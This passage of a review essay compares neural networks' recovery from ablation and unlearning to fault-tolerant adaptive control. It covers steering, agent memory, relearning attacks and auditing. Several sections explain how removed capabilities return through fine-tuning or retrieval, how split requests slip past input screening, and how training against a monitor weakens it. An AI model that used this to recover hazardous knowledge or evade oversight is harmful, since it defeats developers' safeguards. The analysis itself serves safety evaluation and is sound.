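In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) damaged the input instead of the model. They trained small transformers, with attention layers but no MLP layers, to continue error-free number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. At test time they replaced some of the numbers with zeros, always leaving the last one intact, and checked whether the model still gave the right next number.

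They also ablated heads in their ten-layer model, which has eight heads per layer. Each experiment disabled heads in a single layer, and the table shows the percentage of correct answers averaged over these experiments.

| Numbers replaced | No ablation | 4 heads | 6 heads | All 8 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.9 | 95.0 | 93.9 | 95.3 |
| 30% | 67.0 | 68.3 | 65.3 | 65.0 |
| 50% | 22.6 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 22.5 |

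Disabling all the heads in one layer made almost no difference on average. Garg and Beck conclude that recovery relies on what has built up in the residual stream rather than on a specialised head, but an average over ten layers could hide one that matters a great deal. Their ablation also made each head attend equally to all earlier positions, so it still passed on some information. Attention is the only way this model can move information between positions, so the other nine layers must have been moving it. Garg and Beck did not measure whether later heads contributed more after an ablation, which would have shown whether self-repair was involved.

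To see where the damage mattered, the researchers replaced activations from the damaged prompt with those from the intact one. In the first layer, replacing them at a damaged position affected the answer about 20 times as much as at an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, the undamaged positions mattered more, and near the end the answer depended almost entirely on the final position. Five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed the same broad pattern on school science, common-sense and reading questions.

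Success depends on how much of the input is redundant. In 2, 4, 0, 8, 10, the rule can still be inferred from the remaining numbers. Garg and Beck left the answer choices intact when testing the language models, so a model might sometimes have picked the right one without recovering the meaning of the damaged question. Fine-tuning on damaged inputs also helps a lot. After the ten-layer model was fine-tuned on sequences with half the numbers replaced, 90% of the numbers could be replaced before its accuracy fell to half, compared with 40% before fine-tuning.

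None of this restores knowledge missing from the weights. It does suggest that blacking out some sensitive words in a document may not stop a model from using the rest, although Garg and Beck tested only harmless tasks.

A linear probe on the first layer's activations predicted which damaged prompts a language model would get wrong, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.78. Flagging the riskiest 10% of prompts caught between 16% and 33% of the failures, so the probe could help decide which answers to check, but at that threshold it would miss most of the wrong ones.

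### Agents with search and memory

An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as searching the web, and often keeps notes from one conversation to the next. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, argue that removing information from an agent means dealing with its weights, memory and tools together. They extended TOFU with a store of memories and a searchable offline copy of web pages about the invented authors. They tested six unlearned models, made by applying three methods to each of two 8-billion-parameter models, one Llama and one Qwen.

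The paper reports a gap between what the model forgets and what the whole agent forgets, so testing the weights alone is not enough. Its scores are hard to interpret, though. In the paper's illustration, neither the memory nor the web pages had ever contained the forgotten fact. The score measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, so notes about other authors could raise it just by supplying typical phrasing.

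Deleting a note may not be enough either, because the agent may have copied its contents into summaries or a search index. Information can also return from the weights, a process *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) calls information backflow. Suppose a developer deletes a customer's address from an agent's memory, but the model also learned the address in training. The agent can mention it in a later conversation and save it to memory again.

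Restricting access works best when the weights never held the information. *Co-LMLM* (2026) trains a language model to retrieve facts from an external memory instead of storing them in its weights. On the forgotten TOFU questions, deleting the relevant entries made the model statistically indistinguishable from one that had never had them, with no loss of general performance. The unlearning method NPO, which changes the weights, reduced the model's other abilities. After the deletion, a user who has the facts could still put them in the prompt.

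A company that runs a closed model can control its prompts, memory and tools. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model a database of sensitive biology only when it is working for trusted users. The model can learn from the database in context, so vetted researchers get the knowledge without the company having to train a second model. The company can also screen what users paste in, but Shumailov and colleagues warn that someone can split a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts, and that a refusal may itself reveal which recipes are dangerous.

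The developer of an open-weight model cannot stop people from connecting it to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the extra danger is limited when the information is easy to find, because a person could search for it without the model. This argument is weaker if the model can also explain the material or combine many sources. Keeping hazardous details out of public databases would reduce the risk from filtered models, because the models could then get them from neither their weights nor a search.

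## Which control results carry over to neural networks

An adaptive controller can compensate for a stuck actuator only if working parts can replace the failed one, the controller has a measured error and a rule for changing its settings, and the correction fits within the available time and range. A neural network meets few of these conditions during a single forward pass, but more of them during further training or when it uses tools.

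| Condition | One forward pass | Further training | Use with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Often, in backup components | Usually, in any trainable part that receives the right signal | Documents, search results and notes |
| Measured error | None known | The loss, if the data reward the removed function | Sometimes, such as a program that fails to run |
| Adjustment rule | None, since the weights stay fixed | Gradient descent | Another search or another attempt |
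| Time and range | The remaining layers | The training steps and data | The number of attempts and the length of the prompt |

### A forward pass resembles a fixed design

In a forward pass, later layers read the residual stream, so their output depends on what earlier layers did. But no layer compares the model's answer with the right one, and no weights change. Similarly, a fixed controller responds to measurements without changing its settings. Engineers can design such a controller to tolerate certain faults. Training seems to have given networks some of this tolerance, perhaps as a side effect.

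Self-repair looks more like a fixed response than an adaptive controller. An adaptive controller keeps changing its settings while an error remains, whereas a fixed response keeps the same settings even if they restore too little or too much. Self-repair restored too little in Chinchilla and the larger Pythia models and slightly too much in the smaller ones. Running the same prompt again with the same ablation leaves the same shortfall.

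The iterative inference hypothesis would supply something like an error signal, but the evidence for it is mixed.

### Training can meet all four conditions

Gradient descent and adaptive control have a common history. According to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, Tsypkin described adaptation in the 1960s as minimising an average cost Q, and proposed the rule

θ[n] = θ[n−1] − γ[n]∇Q

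where θ stands for the settings and γ for the step size. This is stochastic gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. The proof that it converges needs step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate and a convex cost, meaning roughly a bowl with no false bottoms. The loss of a deep network isn't convex, so the guarantee doesn't come with the rule.

The data determine whether there is a useful error signal. Lo and colleagues pruned a concept that their task required, whereas Casademunt and colleagues' task left little error to correct when they blocked a harmful tendency.

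The analogy with control fails in one case. Kodama and colleagues' networks often recovered an erased clause when they trained only on other clauses. Suppose two tasks share a weight that started at 1, and unlearning lowered it to 0.9. The network still does the permitted task, but slightly worse. Training on the permitted task raises the weight back to 1, which also restores the removed task. Keeping hazardous material out of later training data is therefore not enough to prevent recovery.

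### Text and tools add feedback

Each token that a language model writes becomes part of its next input. This feedback loop, which a single forward pass lacks, probably explains most of the restarts that McKenzie and colleagues saw when they steered Llama off topic. The loop worked only within a narrow range of steering strengths. When they tried ten strengths, successful restarts were most common slightly below the strength at which first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. With much stronger steering, the output broke down into repetition. A controller fails in a similar way when its actuator reaches its limit, because it can no longer produce the correction needed.

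An agent with a search engine can read a page, find that the page doesn't answer the question and search again. But there is no general proof that repeated attempts bring the agent closer to the right answer.

### Where the theorem stops applying

The theorem on stuck actuators covers linear plants. Tao and Joshi describe extensions to some classes of nonlinear systems, but list general nonlinear systems with several inputs and outputs as an open problem. The theorem also requires a fixed reference model and settings that would make the damaged plant match it exactly.

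A language model has no equivalent reference for its activations. The training loss only measures how good the outputs are, and many different internal computations can produce the same outputs. The target can also change, because whoever trains the model next chooses the data.

Passing something like the rank condition therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will recover, and failing it doesn't rule recovery out. The condition is one requirement of a particular guarantee, and it treats B, the matrix that describes how the actuators affect the system, as fixed apart from the failures. Retraining can change a network's equivalent of B by turning parts that did something else into a replacement for the missing part, so the theorem doesn't limit how far a network can recover.

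### Control theory applied directly to language models

*What's the Magic Word?* (2023) defined reachability for language models, with the prompt as the control input. An output is reachable if some prompt leads the model to produce it. By this definition, a removed capability would still be reachable if any prompt brought out the right answer. That test is too easy to pass, because a user can often just put the answer in the prompt and ask the model to repeat it. A more useful measure is how much of the answer the prompt has to contain. For O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, the prompt had to include a passage that stated the answer.

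The paper also notes that reaching an internal state is neither necessary nor sufficient for reaching an output. A model can therefore hold the relevant knowledge in its activations and still never give the answer. The survey *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) treats model editing, activation steering and prompting as ways of controlling a model through its parameters, activations and input, respectively. According to the survey, activation steering still has no formal theory of reachability.

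*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) treats the layers of a network as steps in time and shows that common steering methods are proportional controllers, which correct in proportion to the error. Under a constant disturbance, such a controller leaves a lasting error. For example, if each layer moves the activations 1 unit away from the target and the controller removes half of the existing error, the error settles at 2 units, where the two effects cancel.

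Their remedy adds an integral term, which sums past errors and so keeps growing until the error is gone. In a small Qwen model and a randomly initialised network with 150 layers, proportional steering alone left an error. Adding the integral term brought the error close to zero after an overshoot, and a third term, which responds to how fast the error is changing, reduced the overshoot. The setting θ̂ in Tao and Joshi's controller also accumulates error. Nobody has found a counterpart to this accumulation in the forward pass of an unmodified network.

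Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, object that methods like this compute their corrections in advance, and so don't respond to the activations that actually occur. Their own controller measures the activation z at each layer and adds

u = (β* − v·z)Kv

where v is the direction of a feature, such as toxicity, β* is its target strength and K is a matrix calculated beforehand. If the target is 5 and the current strength is 2, the controller adds 3Kv. Toxic continuations fell from 4.16% to 0.18% in Gemma-2-2B and from 5.14% to 0.12% in Llama-3-8B, with little change in scores on the MMLU exam. Steering towards truthful answers had a higher price. In a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, it raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 53 to 76 but lowered the MMLU score from 79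 to 72.

This matters for the theorem because K relies on a linear approximation of each layer. Skifstad and colleagues calculated these approximations around different prompts and compared their dominant directions, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In Gemma-2-2B, unrelated prompts scored around 0.8 in early and late layers, but in the middle layers even related prompts scored only about 0.5. They also derived a limit on the controller's error that accounts for what the linear approximation misses, and the measured error stayed below it at every layer. However, they had to estimate one constant in that limit from samples, so the test does not provide a worst-case guarantee.

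Transformer layers are thus closer to linear than their equations suggest, at least around ordinary activations, but an ablation can move the activations well outside that region. The controller can also push the activations in any direction at every layer. In Tao and Joshi's terms, B is the identity matrix and no actuator ever fails. A damaged network lacks this advantage because its surviving heads can write only in the directions that their weights allow.

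### Stability theory applied to unlearning

Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, ask when unlearning moves a model away from its trained weights at all. They study a method that lowers the loss on the retain set and raises it on the forget set at the same time. Let w be the distance of one weight from its trained value. Near that value, each step multiplies w by about

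1 − η(1 − α)hᵣ + ηαh_f

where η is the learning rate and α is the emphasis on forgetting. The curvatures hᵣ and h_f measure how sharply the loss on the retain and forget sets rises as the weight moves.

With η = 0.1 and α = 0.3, the factor is 1 − 0.14 + 0.06 = 0.92 if both sets depend on the weight with curvatures of 2. After 50 steps, less than 2% of any displacement remains, so the weight has nearly returned to its old value. If only the forget set depends on the weight, the factor is 1.06, and the displacement grows 18-fold over the same 50 steps. Unlearning therefore makes more progress when the two sets depend on different directions in the weights. The full theory also covers the noise from training on small batches, which makes it easier for the weights to escape.

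The same arithmetic applies to relearning. Once unlearning stops, training on the retain set multiplies a displacement in the shared weight by 0.8 at each step and does not change the other weight. This agrees with Xiao and colleagues' finding that further training mostly reverses changes along directions that many texts share.

Chang and Khanna also predict that a network forgets individually memorised examples more easily than examples that follow a common pattern. They trained image classifiers on pictures with different amounts of added noise, since more noise forces more memorising. After 450 unlearning steps, the average loss on the forget set was 5.6 with the most noise and 2.5 with the least, although the results varied a lot. If this holds for language models, one person's records should be easier to remove than a subject such as virology, which has a lot in common with permitted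 biology.

The theory assumes that the model fits every training example perfectly, which large language models don't do with their pretraining text. It also counts any escape from the old weights as success, but Ataee and Triantafillou's gradient ascent model escaped and lost nearly all its general knowledge.

*SAUL* (2026) uses feedback to control unlearning itself. It reduces the pressure to forget once the model meets a set criterion, which helps preserve other abilities. The paper leaves stronger attacks and general robustness after unlearning to future work. This gap matters because if the criterion covers only the model's output, the pressure eases as soon as the output looks right. BLADE also stops at a threshold, and its models relearned easily.

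### Restored behaviour can come from a new mechanism

In control theory, a controller can reach zero error with the wrong settings. Similarly, a neural network can regain an ability through training without repairing the original mechanism. Miao and Dobs's network, for example, recognised faces again with its original face units permanently off. Training can also restore the original mechanism, as in one language model where retraining brought back the same attention head.

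When Lee and colleagues froze the layers that seemed to produce refusals, the damage from fine-tuning moved to other layers. Anyone who monitors or protects a particular part of a model therefore has to check it again after each round of training. For the same reason, an auditor who finds the old mechanism missing hasn't shown that the ability is gone.

Varied tests help to tell mechanisms apart, for the same reason that engineers vary a reference signal. Suppose two retrained models both score 46% on WMDP-Bio, but one has recovered some biology and the other has only learned to pick the longest answer. If the evaluator rewrites the options to be equally long, the second model's score should fall to about 25%, while the first model's should stay about the same.

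### Normal output can hide a change

A plant that compensates for a fault usually needs more control effort, so Baldo and colleagues measure effort as well as error. The nearest equivalent in a network is how much each remaining part contributes. Ablating the name-mover heads in GPT-2 Small changed its answers little, but the network then depended on backup heads it had not needed before. A developer can measure such shifts by comparing the altered model with the original, but an outside auditor may not have the original.

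After unlearning, the hidden quantity is often the remaining knowledge. *Cascade* (2026) argues that making the right answer less probable can leave private facts recoverable inside the model. Its proposed method therefore also suppresses the internal routes that carry those facts and makes the facts' representations harder to tell apart.

Internal measurements can miss things too, as the probes did in Kaleem's conventionally unlearned models. Measuring how much effort it takes to recover a capability is a useful second check because the evaluator doesn't have to guess where the knowledge is stored. Internal checks are still worthwhile because a developer can easily repeat them after every update. But any monitor becomes less useful when developers train a model against it, because training can change what the monitor measures without removing what it was meant to detect.

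### Retraining tests as active fault diagnosis

*Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (Noom, Soloviev and colleagues, 2024) describes a probabilistic method for active fault diagnosis. After each measurement, the method updates the probability of every possible explanation, then chooses the next input to reduce the risk of a wrong diagnosis.

A relearning test does much the same for an unlearned model. Suppose an evaluator thinks the knowledge is equally likely to be hidden or absent. Ordinary questions give chance-level scores in both cases, so they don't change this estimate. The evaluator then retrains the model on some of the unlearned facts and tests it on others unrelated to them, as Deeb and Roger did. If recovery has a 90% chance when the knowledge is hidden and a 10% chance when it is absent, seeing recovery raises the probability of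 hidden knowledge from 50% to 90%.

A badly chosen test gives the evaluator no information. For example, if the training text contains the answers, recovery might have a 90% chance in both cases, so the probability stays at 50%.

The comparison also has limits. Baldo and colleagues worry that test signals could endanger a machine in operation, but a developer can retrain a separate copy of the model. That copy may regain a dangerous ability, so the developer has to keep it secure. Finding the best test is also much harder for a language model. Noom and colleagues cite an earlier method that needed 7.5 hours to plan inputs for three small candidate models, even with only three possible input values. Nobody can calculate the most revealing way to retrain a large network, so evaluators have to try many datasets, learning rates and training lengths. A model that resists them all may still regain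 the ability under an attack that nobody tried.

### Which condition each intervention removes

| Intervention | Condition it removes | What can still restore the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating one component | None completely | Backup components, weaker opposition from other parts, or further training |
| Ablating a component and its backups | Redundancy within the forward pass | Further training |
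| Refusal training and most unlearning | None reliably | A little further training |
| Blocking a concept during fine-tuning | The error signal along the blocked direction | Another direction, if the task rewards the concept |
| Filtering pretraining data, or distilling an unlearned model into a new one | Redundancy, by leaving little stored knowledge to draw on | Training on the missing subject, or documents in the prompt |
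| Defences against harmful fine-tuning | Time and range, up to the attack strength the developer planned for | Longer or different training |
| Withholding the weights | The adjustment rule, for outsiders | Prompts and tools, or fine-tuning that the developer offers |
| Restricting documents, search and memory | Redundancy outside the model | A user who already has the material |

Withholding the weights is unusual because it leaves the model unchanged. Outsiders cannot run gradient descent on the weights, but the developer and anyone who steals them can. A company that sells fine-tuning gives part of the adjustment rule back to its customers, although the company can still choose the loss.

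An intervention that removes one condition for an ability may leave another route to it open. A company that runs a closed model can therefore use filtering, restrict documents and withhold the weights.
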